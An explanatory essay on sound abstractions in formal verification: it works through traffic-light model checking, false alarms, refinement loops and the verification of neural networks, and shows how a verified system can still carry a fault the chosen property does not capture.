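# When a sound abstraction of an AI system hides the failure that matters

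## What an abstraction is and what a sound one promises

An abstraction of a computer system is a simpler description that merges some details and drops others. Engineers need abstractions because the full description is nearly always too large to examine. A program with a few dozen variables can have more possible states than any computer could list, and a neural network that takes images has more possible inputs than anyone could try. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has some property, therefore works mostly on abstractions. Two newer practices in AI safety also do this, though less formally. Interpretability research explains in human terms what a trained network computes, and safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use.

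Verification has an exact account, which the other two mostly lack, of when a conclusion about the simple description also holds for the full one. This is called soundness. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the general theory, abstract interpretation, in 1977. A sound analysis can be right every time and still hide the failure that matters.

### States, traces and properties

The *concrete model* is the full mathematical description of a system. Cousot and Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation Frameworks*, write a program as a transition system: a set of states, the states in which it may start, the states in which it may end, and a relation that pairs each state with its possible successors. A *state* is a snapshot of everything in the model at one moment. A *trace* is one complete run, recorded as a sequence of states. (For a network that classifies images the runs are short. Numbers go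 in, pass through the layers and come out as scores.)

A *property* is a claim about the model's behaviour that either holds or fails. Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, draws each possible run of a program as a curve and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone, so the program is safe when no curve enters the zone. Testing checks only some of the curves, an *under-approximation*, so it can miss one that enters the zone. An *over-approximation* allows every behaviour of the concrete model and possibly more, like a broad band drawn around all the curves. The program is safe if the band stays clear of the zone, but it may also be safe if the band touches the zone, because the part that touches may contain no real curve (a false alarm, or *spurious counterexample*).

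*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines an analysis as *sound* if, whenever it returns "true" for a property, the property holds of the concrete model. It is *complete* if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Either one is easy to satisfy alone. A tool that always answers "unknown" is sound, since it never asserts anything. Cousot and Cousot formally include this "I don't know" in their theory, as a description that is correct for every program but gives no information about any of them. A search for counterexamples that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues note, but its answer is not a proof. Cousot explains that no automatic method can be both sound and complete for programs in general, because questions about all possible runs of an arbitrary program are undecidable. Verification keeps soundness and accepts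 some incompleteness.

### The two maps

Suppose that a whole-number variable in some program takes the values 2, 3 and 9 on its various runs, and that an analysis keeps track only of ranges. It records the interval [2, 9]. The *abstraction map*, written α, takes the set {2, 3, 9} to that interval. The *concretisation map*, γ, goes back the other way and takes the interval to everything it could stand for, here the eight whole numbers from 2 to 9. Five of those eight never occur in the program. But none of the values that do occur has gone missing, and that is the basic soundness condition:

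c ⊑ γ(α(c)), for every set of concrete behaviours c.

For sets, the sign ⊑ means "is contained in". The classical framework of Cousot and Cousot asks for a little more, namely that the two maps fit together so that

α(c) ⊑ a exactly when c ⊑ γ(a).

Mathematicians call such a pair a Galois connection. The left side compares two descriptions: [2, 9] lies within [0, 10]. The right side compares two sets of behaviours: 2, 3 and 9 are all among the numbers from 0 to 10. Because the two comparisons always agree, a tool can make the cheap one and its user can draw the conclusion about the other. (Put α(c) in place of a, and the first condition drops out.)

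Programs also do things to their values. Let F be one step of the program, which turns a set of possible values into a set of possible results, and let F♯ be the corresponding step that the tool performs on descriptions. The abstract step is sound when

α(F(c)) ⊑ F♯(α(c)),

that is, when the abstract result covers every concrete result. Sound steps chain together into a sound analysis of the whole. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) applies the same scheme to the operators of a neural network. Take a single neuron that computes max(0, 2x − 1), for inputs x anywhere between 0 and 1. Doubling and subtracting turns the interval [0, 1] into [−1, 1], and taking the maximum with zero turns that into [0, 1]. So the output never exceeds 1, for infinitely many inputs, and the proof needed only arithmetic on endpoints.

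For a whole program, *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 1996) requires the computed abstract result to contain the abstraction of the real one, and calls the analysis complete when the two are equal. A complete analysis loses nothing beyond what α drops, but it cannot recover that information. For example, a complete interval analysis will find [2, 9] for the variable above and cannot settle whether the variable is ever 5.

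A verification query about a neural network asks whether every input in some region gives an output that meets some condition. In the most common kind, the region is all images within a small distance of a given image, and the condition is that the correct label y scores higher than every wrong label i: f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every image x in the region (notation from Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*). The best current tools propagate linear bounds through the layers, which are similar to the intervals above but tighter, and split the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

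### A traffic light with a hidden fault

Grumberg's *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* uses a much smaller example, the controller of an American traffic light, which always goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The abstraction keeps red and merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The map back is then γ(red) = {red} and γ(go) = {green, yellow}.

The abstract model also needs transitions. Under *existential abstraction*, one abstract state leads to another whenever at least one concrete state in the first leads to a concrete state in the second. Likewise, an abstract state is a starting state if at least one of its concrete states is.

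The abstraction groups green and yellow into one state, go. Red leads to green, so red leads to go. Green leads to yellow, so go leads to itself. Yellow leads to red, so go leads to red. The abstraction over-approximates the light because the loop at go allows a run that never returns to red, which the real controller does not. Grumberg uses this loop to show that "red comes round again and again" is true of the light but fails in the abstraction.

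The abstraction can be trusted when it shows that a property holds in every run. In the abstract model, for example, red never follows red, because the only arrow out of red leads to go. The same must be true of the real controller. The rule for drawing arrows gives every concrete step a corresponding abstract step, so every concrete run has an abstract run that agrees with it at each moment on whether the light is red. A concrete run that broke the property would therefore have a matching abstract run that also broke it, and there is none. Grumberg states the general theorem for all *universal* properties, meaning claims about every run of the system.

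Now add a second controller, with a fault. From green it usually goes to yellow, but now and then it jumps straight to red, and drivers approaching at speed get no warning. Its abstraction comes out like this:

| Concrete transition | Abstract transition | Correct controller | Faulty controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| red → green | red → go | yes | yes |
| green → yellow | go → go | yes | yes |
| yellow → red | go → red | yes | yes |
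| green → red | go → red | no | yes |

The dangerous jump adds an arrow from go to red, and that arrow was there already. If both controllers start in the same state, they have exactly the same abstract model. A tool that receives only the abstract model receives the same input in both cases, so it has to return the same answers. (The fault must be intermittent for this to work. A controller that always skipped yellow would have no step from green to yellow, hence no loop at go, and the difference would show.)

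The theorem still holds here. Red never follows red in the faulty controller, and every other universal property that holds in the abstract model holds in the controller too. The fault violates a different property, that the light only turns red from yellow, which can't be stated in a vocabulary whose only colour word is "red". Under Grumberg's definitions, concrete states may share an abstract state only if they agree on every basic fact in the vocabulary, so adding "the light is yellow" would require separate abstract states for green and yellow. An engineer who never thought to ask about yellow would get a true verdict of "safe", whereas asking would have required a finer model, which would have revealed the fault.

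### Where the failure can hide

That leaves a puzzle. If every "safe" verdict from a sound analysis is true, how does anyone come to harm in a system that passed? The answer is that the soundness theorem covers only part of the way from the abstract model to the street. The whole way takes five premises:

1. The tool is right: the software carries out the analysis it is supposed to carry out.
2. The abstraction over-approximates the concrete model.
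3. The property transfers: it belongs to a kind that carries over from an over-approximation to the thing approximated.
4. The concrete model matches the deployed system, meaning what actually runs, with its hardware, its other software and its surroundings.
5. The property rules out the harm.

Each of them can fail while the other four hold.

Verifiers are programs and have bugs. In the 2023 round of the annual competition for neural network verifiers, the Marabou team reported 100% verification on a set of problems about vision transformers. Zhou and colleagues recount that the result was later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No participant had found a counterexample in that set, so nothing contradicted the claim at the time. Zhou and colleagues then trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, hidden from the usual search methods, and found bugs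 in three leading verifiers, including Marabou. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list at least one faulty result for 8 of 13 tools, including one for the overall winner. That count includes tools that reported a violation but failed to supply the counterexample, so it overstates the number of false "safe" verdicts by an amount the table does not show.

Some verification is more reliable than this. seL4 is an operating-system kernel whose developers have proved it correct with a general-purpose proof assistant, a program built so that very little of its own code has to be trusted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* advises anyone who worries about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead. With neural network verifiers, the tool itself is still a concern.

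An abstract model can fail to over-approximate the system by mistake or on purpose. Suppose the traffic light's program contains a branch that can hold the light on red indefinitely. Existential abstraction would give red an arrow to itself. If an engineer draws the abstract model from memory and leaves that arrow out, the checker will prove that every red ends. Tool builders make similar omissions on purpose. Livshits and co-authors (2015) describe the typical realistic program analysis as having a sound core that over-approximates most common language features, but including only some of the possible behaviours of certain features that experts know to be difficult. Modelling those features in full would make the analysis too slow or too imprecise to be useful. For neural networks, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) separates the proof that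 the abstract network has the property from the proof that it over-approximates the original network, without which the first proof guarantees nothing about the original.

The premise people are most likely to overlook is that the property transfers from the abstract model to the real system, since this can fail even when the tool and the abstraction are both faultless. Suppose the city wants to know whether the controller *can* keep a road open indefinitely for ambulances. The abstract model has a run that stays in go forever, so a checker that looks for such a run finds one, but the real light cannot do this. Grumberg's theorem doesn't apply here because it covers claims about all runs, and this is a claim that some run exists.

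Even a flawless verdict on the concrete model applies only to the model. This is the central point of *The Limits of Correctness*, an early critique of program verification by the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985). He observes that correctness proofs relate a program to a model, but that no comparable theory relates the model to the world. In one of his examples, many traffic lights change when a metal detector under the road registers a vehicle, but bicycles contain too little iron to set it off. A proof that every waiting vehicle eventually gets a green light could be valid for a model in which every vehicle trips the detector, and a cyclist would still be left waiting. The mismatch can also be inside the machine. As Szász and colleagues point out, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in the single-precision arithmetic common in computing. A network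 proved safe with exact real numbers is therefore, strictly, a different function from the one the chip computes.

The faulty traffic light breaks the last premise. The tool worked, the abstraction covered everything, the property was of the right kind, and the concrete model presumably matched the physical light. Drivers still ran into each other, because "red never follows red" has little to do with why cars crash. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the software newsletter Computer Things, gives a simpler example. A function meant to add one to a number subtracts one instead, but it passes verification because the only stated requirement was that it take a whole number and return a whole number. Even the developers of seL4, whose proofs are about as strong as any in existence, caution that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not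 capture.

The last two premises can be hard to tell apart. Computer Things cites the old proofs of binary search, which treated whole numbers as unlimited in size, although in most programming languages they can overflow. One can call that a wrong property or a wrong assumption about the machine, and the same is true of the bicycle example. The label matters little as long as somebody has checked both the property and the assumption.

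### Interpretations and safety cases

Smith's account of models applies well beyond verification. Every model must keep some details, drop others and group similar things together, because a model that left nothing out would be as unmanageable as the world. An interpretation of a neural network is a model in this sense. It replaces many activations, the numbers inside the running network, with a few named quantities, and it treats all internal states that agree on those quantities as equivalent, much as "go" stands for both green and yellow lights. So is a safety case. It replaces a system and its surroundings with a set of claims and the evidence for them, so its reader can't distinguish between two systems that support the same claims with the same evidence.

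Interpretations and safety cases usually lack a map from the description back to the behaviours it allows. To call one sound in the strict sense, someone would have to write down all the behaviours that the explanation or argument allows, then show that the system's real behaviour is among them. Causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a network with interventions on a simpler algorithm, is one attempt to make the relation between description and system exact. Without an exact relation of some kind, the second of the five premises is unproven, and an omission in the description can hide a fault even from someone who asked the right question.

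## False alarms: what a sound analysis gives up

Take a neural network with one input x, between 0 and 1, that computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

ReLU(x), a very common operation in neural networks, is the larger of x and 0. The network subtracts ReLU(x) from itself, so y is always 0 and the property y ≤ 0.5 holds. Interval analysis cannot prove this. The interval for ReLU(x) is [0, 1], and subtracting [0, 1] from itself gives [−1, 1], because the analysis allows one copy of ReLU(x) to be 1 while the other is 0. That interval contains values above 0.5, so the tool raises a false alarm.

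The subtraction rule is correct for two unrelated numbers between 0 and 1. But intervals record only each number's range, so the analysis loses the fact that these two are always equal. No input makes one copy of ReLU(x) equal to 1 and the other equal to 0, so the alarm is false, like the one about the abstract traffic light that could stay on "go" forever.

### When an abstraction loses nothing

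The condition for completeness is the earlier one for soundness with an equals sign in place of ⊑:

α(f(c)) = f♯(α(c)).

The left side runs the real computation f on the inputs c and then abstracts the results. The right side abstracts the inputs first and then applies the tool's own step f♯. For the network above, the left side is [0, 0] and the right side is [−1, 1].

Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato (2015), in *Analyzing Program Analyses*, prove that if an analysis is complete for a program and the abstraction can express the property exactly, then every alarm about that property is real. (Intervals can express "y is at most 0.5" exactly but not "y is nonzero", because the nonzero numbers do not form an interval.) They also show that completeness depends on how the program is written as well as on what it computes. For example, a tool that tracks only signs can determine that 2 × 3 is positive,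 but not that 2 × (3 − 1) + 2 is, even though both equal 6, because a positive number minus 1 need not be positive. Similarly, simplifying the formula in the ReLU example to y = 0 before the analysis would prevent the alarm.

Rewriting can't remove every false alarm. In *Program analysis*, Bruni and Gori (2024) give the example of a program that computes the absolute value of an odd whole number x. The possible results are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the smallest interval containing them is [1, ∞). But the analysis also has to represent x as an interval, and the smallest interval containing all the odd numbers, positive and negative, contains every whole number, including 0. Since the absolute value of 0 is 0, even the most precise interval step returns [0, ∞). If the program then divides by the result, the tool warns of a division by zero that can't happen.

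The interval fills the gap between the actual values −1 and 1, and the 0 this adds causes the false alarm. Giacobazzi and his co-authors trace the false alarms of interval analysis in several small programs to such gaps. A gap causes a false alarm only if the program treats the values in it differently from the values around it.

### Completeness for some inputs only

Few abstractions are complete for every possible input. Intervals fail even on a test as simple as "is x below 0?". Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic for Locally Complete Abstract Interpretations*, therefore weaken the requirement. An abstraction is *locally complete* for a computation f on one particular set of inputs p if

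α(f(p)) = α(f(γ(α(p)))).

The right side abstracts p, takes every value the abstraction could stand for, and runs the real computation on all of them. Local completeness means that the values added to p don't change the final description. The absolute value program fails this test on odd numbers of both signs but passes on negative odd numbers, because the interval (−∞, −1] excludes 0 and the program gives the correct result, [1, ∞).

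A drawback of local completeness is that it doesn't automatically carry over from one step to the next. In an example from Bruni and colleagues, a program subtracts 2 from x if x is positive and flips its sign otherwise. If x starts as 2 or 6, it is 0 or 4 after one pass, and the tool's interval [0, 4] is the best one available. After a second pass x is 0 or 2. But the tool started that pass from [0, 4], which contains 1, and 1 − 2 is −1, so it reports [−1, 2] when the best interval is [0, 2]. So someone has to check local completeness at every step, for the values that actually reach that step.

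Their logic combines these checks into a proof. A completed proof gives a set Q of results that real runs produce, with the same abstraction as the full set of real results. Q can be much smaller than the full set. Suppose a counter starts at 1 or 999 and may then move up or down any number of times between 0 and 1000. The proof gives Q = {0, 2, 1000}. For any property that intervals can express, the program is correct exactly when these three numbers satisfy it. So the counter never exceeds 1000, and the claim that it stays at 100 or above is false, because 0 and 2 are real violations. If one of the checks fails, there is no proof and the engineer still doesn't know which alarms are real.

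### Why no tool can rule them out in advance

Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato proved that no test can determine, for every program, whether a given abstraction will produce false alarms on it. This holds for any abstraction that a computer can work with, apart from two trivial ones.

One of these abstractions keeps every detail, so it simplifies nothing. The other gives every program the same description, "anything can happen", and is sound only in the trivial way that a tool that always answers "unknown" is sound. It also satisfies the completeness equation, because both sides always equal "anything". Yet a verifier using it could never verify a property that could conceivably fail. The theorem that complete analyses raise only real alarms doesn't help, because it covers only properties that the abstraction can express, and this one can express only what is true of every state.

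Every other abstraction is incomplete for some program, and the proof shows how to build such a program. For intervals, suppose the inputs are 0 and 2, and the program turns 1 into 100 and leaves every other value unchanged. The real results are 0 and 2, but the interval [0, 2] contains 1, so a sound interval analysis must include 100 as a possible result. The general construction takes a value that the abstraction adds to some set of real values, and defines a program that sends it far outside the abstracted set.

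The theorem is that the programs for which a nontrivial abstraction is complete are not *recursively enumerable*, which means that no procedure, however long it runs, can list all of them and nothing else. The same is true of the programs for which it is incomplete. The proof uses the halting problem. For any program P, one can write a second program that behaves like the problem program above if P eventually stops, and like a program for which the abstraction is complete if P runs forever. A list of all the complete cases would therefore yield a list of all programs that run forever, which no procedure can produce. Tools can still prove completeness for many individual programs, and the same paper supplies rules for doing so, but they will always miss some.

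### Tighter bounds for neural networks

Ordinary ReLU networks have no loops, so this theorem doesn't apply to them. Computing their exact range of outputs is possible in principle but coNP-hard, and verifiers use over-approximation for large networks. The two remaining ways to avoid false alarms are to build networks that suit the analysis or to tighten the analysis.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that interval analysis can fail to verify a simple task even for networks built to suit it. The network takes a single number as input and must give a negative output at every point less than 1 away from −2 or 2, and a positive output at every point less than 1 away from 0. A network with one hidden layer can do this, but interval analysis cannot prove it for any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape. The output must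 be exactly 0 at −1 and 1, where the sign changes. The paper shows that when a network gives the same output at two separate points, there is a smaller range strictly between them for which interval analysis also includes that output among the possible ones. So there is a range inside (−1, 1) where the network's output is always positive but the analysis still allows 0.

In 2021, according to the same paper, the best methods could certify about 60% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while ordinary networks classified over 95% of them correctly. The paper offers its theorem as an explanation, but the theorem can explain only part of the gap, because its proof needs the network to be right all the way to the boundary. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) recounts an earlier theorem that for any continuous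 function and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function so that interval analysis is accurate to within that error. So some network can provably classify the three points out to distance 0.99. Depth matters, though. Mirman and colleagues show that no network with one hidden layer can provably classify nine points that lie 2 apart with alternating signs, even if it only has to be right within distance 0.5 of each.

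Better analyses keep some of the relations that intervals drop. The *triangle relaxation* encloses the graph of each ReLU in the smallest triangle that contains it, and keeps track of how each neuron's output depends on its input. This settles the opening example, because for x between 0 and 1 the ReLU has no bend, so both terms equal x and their difference is 0. If x ranges from −1 to 1, the analysis uses two separate triangles for two terms that are always equal. At x = 0, each triangle allows values from 0 to 0.5, so the analysis puts y between −0.5 and 0.5. It can prove y ≤ 0.5 but gives a false alarm for y ≤ 0.4.

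The triangle relaxation is the tightest analysis that encloses each neuron separately in a convex shape, but it is still imprecise on simple functions. Baader and colleagues prove that for any finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers, the triangle relaxation fails to find the exact range of outputs on some box of inputs, even though checking two corners of the box is enough to find it. The natural network for this function is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are between 0 and 1, its true maximum is 1, but interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2 and the triangle relaxation gives 1.5.

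*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a relaxation which considers a neuron together with all the inputs to its layer gets exactly 1 here. It also shows that analysing more neurons jointly, however many, would not remove the problem altogether. In its example, the first layers of a network map the input region onto a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, a measure of distance from (1, 1). No point of the shape is closer than 1, so the output is never below 1. But convex relaxations can describe only shapes without dents, and the smallest such shape that covers the triangle and its spikes also covers (1, 1), so the analysis has to allow an output of 0.

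(1, 1) is a value that the abstraction adds to fill a gap, like the 0 among the odd numbers. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a large constant can make the error arbitrarily large. Analysing several layers together doesn't fix this either, unless the analysis covers the whole network at once. For any fixed fraction below one, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which analysing that fraction of the layers together still fails. They do this by padding the middle of the network with layers that do nothing. They call this result the *universal convex barrier*, and have checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

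These theorems prove that bad networks exist, but they don't show how often a trained network behaves like one. A convex relaxation can still give exact answers if one splits the input region into small enough pieces. One can also rewrite the network into an equivalent one that the relaxation handles exactly, but the rewriting in the proof uses the exact output range, which the analysis was supposed to find. In practice, many developers adapt the network to the tool. Baader and co-authors observed in 2023 that all the leading methods for training verifiable networks relied on intervals, which severely reduced accuracy.

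### A real failure among the false ones

A sound tool puts every real violation on its list of alarms. The list can be so long that nobody finds them. As an invented illustration, suppose a tool raises 1,000 alarms, of which 10 are real, and a reviewer has time to check 100, picked at random. The chance of missing all ten is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35.

On average the reviewer finds one real fault. The reviewer would have to check about 260 alarms for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and 995 for a 95% chance of finding all ten. The tool is still sound, because it never reported the system as safe. But after 100 false alarms in a row, a tired reviewer may well conclude that the system is safe.

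O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, recalls that when he was a graduate student, the conventional wisdom was that nobody would use a program analyser with a high rate of false alarms, and that keeping the rate down took up a large share of the work on every project. He adds that some developers now seem willing to tolerate many false alarms.

Sorting the alarms takes less work than removing them. Giacobazzi and his co-authors suggest ranking alarms by whether one can prove the analysis complete for the program. In one of their examples, a loop counts x down from 9 to 0 and y up from 0 to 9, and the property to check is that y ends below 9. Interval analysis finds only that y ends at 0 or above, so it raises an alarm that may or may not be real. A finer abstraction that also tracks sums and differences of variables finds that y ends at exactly 9.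 This second analysis is complete for the program, so its alarm is real and belongs at the top of the list.

An alarm's low rank means only that nobody has proved the analysis complete. If the abstraction handles part of the program badly, a real fault in that part will rank low, among the alarms a busy reviewer never reaches.

### Unsound on purpose

The other way to shorten the list is to give up some soundness. Livshits and co-authors call tools that do this "soundy" and defend them in *In Defense of Soundiness*. Every realistic tool they knew of for analysing whole programs made unsound choices on purpose. A standard example involves `eval`, a JavaScript command that runs text as code. A sound tool that can't work out what the text will be must assume it could do anything, which spoils the analysis of everything that follows. Many tools instead assume that it does nothing.

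Their case against full soundness is mainly practical. Full soundness makes an analysis less precise, which also makes it slower, because it has to track huge sets of possibilities. Many users also don't need a guarantee. A programmer looking for bugs is better off with a short list of likely ones.

Suppose, using the earlier invented numbers, that ignoring a few awkward features cuts the list from 1,000 alarms to 50, of which 6 are real. The reviewer can now read all 50 and find six faults, instead of about one with the sound tool, which is plainly better for finding bugs. But the other four faults are no longer on the list, and once the six are fixed the tool will report no problems. Anyone who takes that as proof of safety is relying on an abstraction that leaves out real behaviours, which breaks the second of the five premises.

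Only measurement can settle whether a particular omission is worth it. Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, made what they describe as the first systematic attempt to document and evaluate such choices in one tool, the .NET analyser Clousot. *Type Unsoundness in Practice* examines Dart, a programming language whose designers let its type checker miss some errors to spare programmers many false warnings. In tests on 2.4 million lines of code, only some of the sources of unsoundness proved justified.

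Where a verdict of "safe" has to count as evidence, the rules are stricter. Chapman's *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software* quotes DO-333, the aviation industry's guidance on formal methods, under which an analysis counts as formal only if it never asserts a property that is false. Livshits and co-authors don't claim that soundy tools meet that standard. They ask researchers to disclose which features an analysis ignores and to test how much this matters on real programs. A tool that is "sound except for `eval`" offers little assurance about large JavaScript programs, because very few of them avoid `eval`.

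## Refinement loops and when they stop

A false alarm can help locate where the abstraction is too coarse, because somewhere along the spurious run it has merged states that behave differently. Separating just those states removes the alarm and keeps the rest of the model small. Engineers mostly built their abstractions by hand until 2000, when Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this refinement in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*.

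### From alarm to split

The procedure is a *refinement loop*:

1. Build an abstract model that over-approximates the concrete one.
2. Check the property on the abstract model. If it holds, stop and report that the system has the property.
3. If it fails, take the counterexample and try to reproduce it on the concrete model. If that works, stop and report a real violation.
4. If the counterexample is spurious, split an abstract state so that it disappears, and go back to step 2.

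A pass in step 2 carries over to the concrete model because the loop handles only universal properties.

For step 1, Clarke and colleagues group states using the conditions that appear in the program and the property. Two states share an abstract state when every condition has the same truth value in both. Suppose x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the only conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine combinations then form five abstract states. For example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) share one because x = y is true in both and the other two conditions are false.

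Their example for step 3 has twelve states in four blocks: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}. The checker returns a counterexample that passes through the blocks in order. To test it, the tool follows all the matching concrete runs at once. It begins with the starting states in the first block, which are 1, 2 and 3. Their successors in the next block are 4, 5 and 6, and the only successor of these in the third block is 9. State 9 has no successor in the last block, so no concrete run matches. In symbols, if the counterexample visits the abstract states a₁, a₂, … and I is the set of starting states, the tool computes

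S₁ = γ(a₁) ∩ I, and then Sᵢ = Image(Sᵢ₋₁) ∩ γ(aᵢ),

where Image gives all the successors of a set. The counterexample is real exactly when none of these sets is empty.

The abstract model had an arrow from the third block to the fourth because state 7 leads there, but no run along this path ever reaches 7. Grumberg calls 9 a *dead-end* state, since runs reach it but cannot continue along the path. State 7 is a *bad* state because it has the onward step that produced the false counterexample. State 8 is neither, so it is *irrelevant*. The split has to put 9 and 7 into different abstract states, and 8 can go with either. The choice is harder in larger models. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest new abstract states is NP-hard in general, but easy if there are no irrelevant states. Their tool puts the irrelevant states with the bad ones, which always removes the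 counterexample but may create more abstract states than necessary.

Every split adds an abstract state, and there can never be more abstract states than concrete ones. So if the concrete model is finite, the loop must end, at worst with the full model restored.

There is no such limit when the model has infinitely many states. Take a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 forever, and the property that it never equals −1. The first abstraction has two states, "−1" and "anything else", with an arrow from "anything else" to "−1" because −2 + 1 = −1. The alarm is false because the counter never reaches −2. Here 0 is the dead-end state and −2 is the bad state. If the tool splits off only −2, it gets another false alarm through −3, then one through −4, and never finishes. It can prove the property after one round by splitting on whether the number is negative.

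The largest test in the 2000 paper was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu, which two leading model checkers of the time could not handle. The new tool abstracted 144 variables, refined three times and found a previously unknown bug. But Fujitsu's engineers had already cut the design by hand from about 61,500 lines of code to 10,600. The tool took this shortened version as its concrete model, so refinement could restore details the tool had merged but not the parts of the design the engineers had removed.

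### The traffic light again

The abstract traffic light, with its states "red" and "go", raised a false alarm about the property that red keeps recurring. The counterexample is the run red, go, go, go and so on forever. Following it on the correct controller gives {red}, then {green}, then {yellow}, then nothing, because yellow leads only to red. The tool can stop there. Clarke and colleagues prove that a limited number of rounds is enough to test a counterexample that repeats forever when each abstract state has finitely many members. Yellow is the dead-end state and green is the bad one, so the tool splits "go" into green and yellow, which restores the original three-state controller. Every run now passes through red at every third step, and the checker proves the property.

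The faulty controller, which sometimes jumps from green straight to red, has the same abstract model and so produces the same counterexample. The test also gives the same sets, because the jump to red leaves "go" and is excluded from the calculation. The tool makes the same split and checks the property again. The light still keeps returning to red, if anything sooner than before, so the faulty controller passes.

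Before the split, the two controllers had identical abstract models, so no tool could have distinguished them. After it, the models differ by one arrow, from green to red, which is the fault. The tool's model therefore contains the fault when the tool reports that the property holds. But step 2 checks only the property it was given, and no other step checks for anything else. If the city had chosen "red never follows red" instead, the loop would have ended at the first check, without splitting "go".

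### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, apply the loop to neural networks by merging neurons instead of states. The property is that the network's output never exceeds some threshold. They build a smaller network N′ whose output is never below that of the original network N:

N′(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x.

If N′ stays under the threshold, N does too.

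Merging two arbitrary neurons could raise or lower the output, so the tool first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value always moves the output in the same direction. The tool can then merge copies of the same kind within a layer. If raising the copies' values raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of each pair of outgoing weights.

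Suppose the original network returns 3 for some input and the merged one returns 5. This input is harmless if the threshold is 10. If the threshold is 4, the verifier reports it as a counterexample, and running the original network on it shows the alarm is false. The tool then splits a merged neuron, choosing one whose weights and value on this input differ most from the original neuron's. If this brings the merged network's output below the threshold, say to 3.5, the alarm is gone. Otherwise, the tool splits again. Because it merges only at the start and only splits afterwards, at worst it ends up with the original network.

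*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of this worst case. An input x feeds two neurons with weights 10 and 1, and these feed the output with weights 3 and 4. For positive x, the output is 3 × 10x + 4 × x = 34x. Merging the two neurons produces one with incoming weight 10 and outgoing weight 7, so the output becomes 70x. If x lies between 20 and 21 and the threshold is 800, the original network never exceeds 714, but the merged one outputs at least 1,400. The only possible split restores the original network, so the whole process takes longer than checking that network directly.

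They fix this by changing the threshold as well. Over this range, the merged network's output exceeds the original's by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686. So if the merged output stays at or below 800 + 686 = 1,486, the original stays at or below 800. The merged network's maximum output is 1,470, so the proof needs no refinement.

The measured gains were uneven. Elboher and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. They compared the verifier Marabou with and without merging, allowing 20 hours per query. On 90 queries about the networks' advice, merging raised the number solved from 35 to 58. On 900 queries about whether a small change in the input could change the advice, merging lowered the number solved from 893 to 805, although the median time on queries that both versions solved fell from 15 seconds to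 0.026 seconds. The copying step was part of the cause, because it turns 300 hidden neurons into as many as 1,200 before merging starts. In the set of 90, the networks on which the tool reached its answer were on average larger than the originals.

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs at most two copies of each neuron and can also freeze a neuron at its highest or lowest possible value. With the largest input changes tested and a one-hour limit, its tool settled 886 of 900 ACAS Xu queries, while Elboher and colleagues' tool settled 327 or 233, depending on its settings. Cohen and colleagues found that adjusting the threshold raised the number of finished queries from 1,618 to 2,674, though it lowered the number for one of their four groups of networks.

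### Splitting the problem instead

Most leading verifiers now refine by *branch-and-bound* instead, which keeps the network whole and divides the problem into cases. The verifier computes bounds for each case, discards the cases it can prove safe and divides the others again.

Splitting the input range removes the false alarm about y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). For x between 0 and 1, interval analysis allowed y to be as high as 1, so it could not prove y ≤ 0.5. If the range is split at 0.5, both terms lie in [0, 0.5] on the lower half and in [0.5, 1] on the upper half. Interval analysis then bounds y within [−0.5, 0.5] on each half, which proves the property.

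However, each piece of width w still leaves an error of w, so proving y ≤ 0.001 by repeated halving takes 1,024 pieces. No number of pieces will prove y ≤ 0, which is also true. The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each input once gives 2ᵈ pieces for d inputs, and even a very small colour photograph has about 3,000 inputs.

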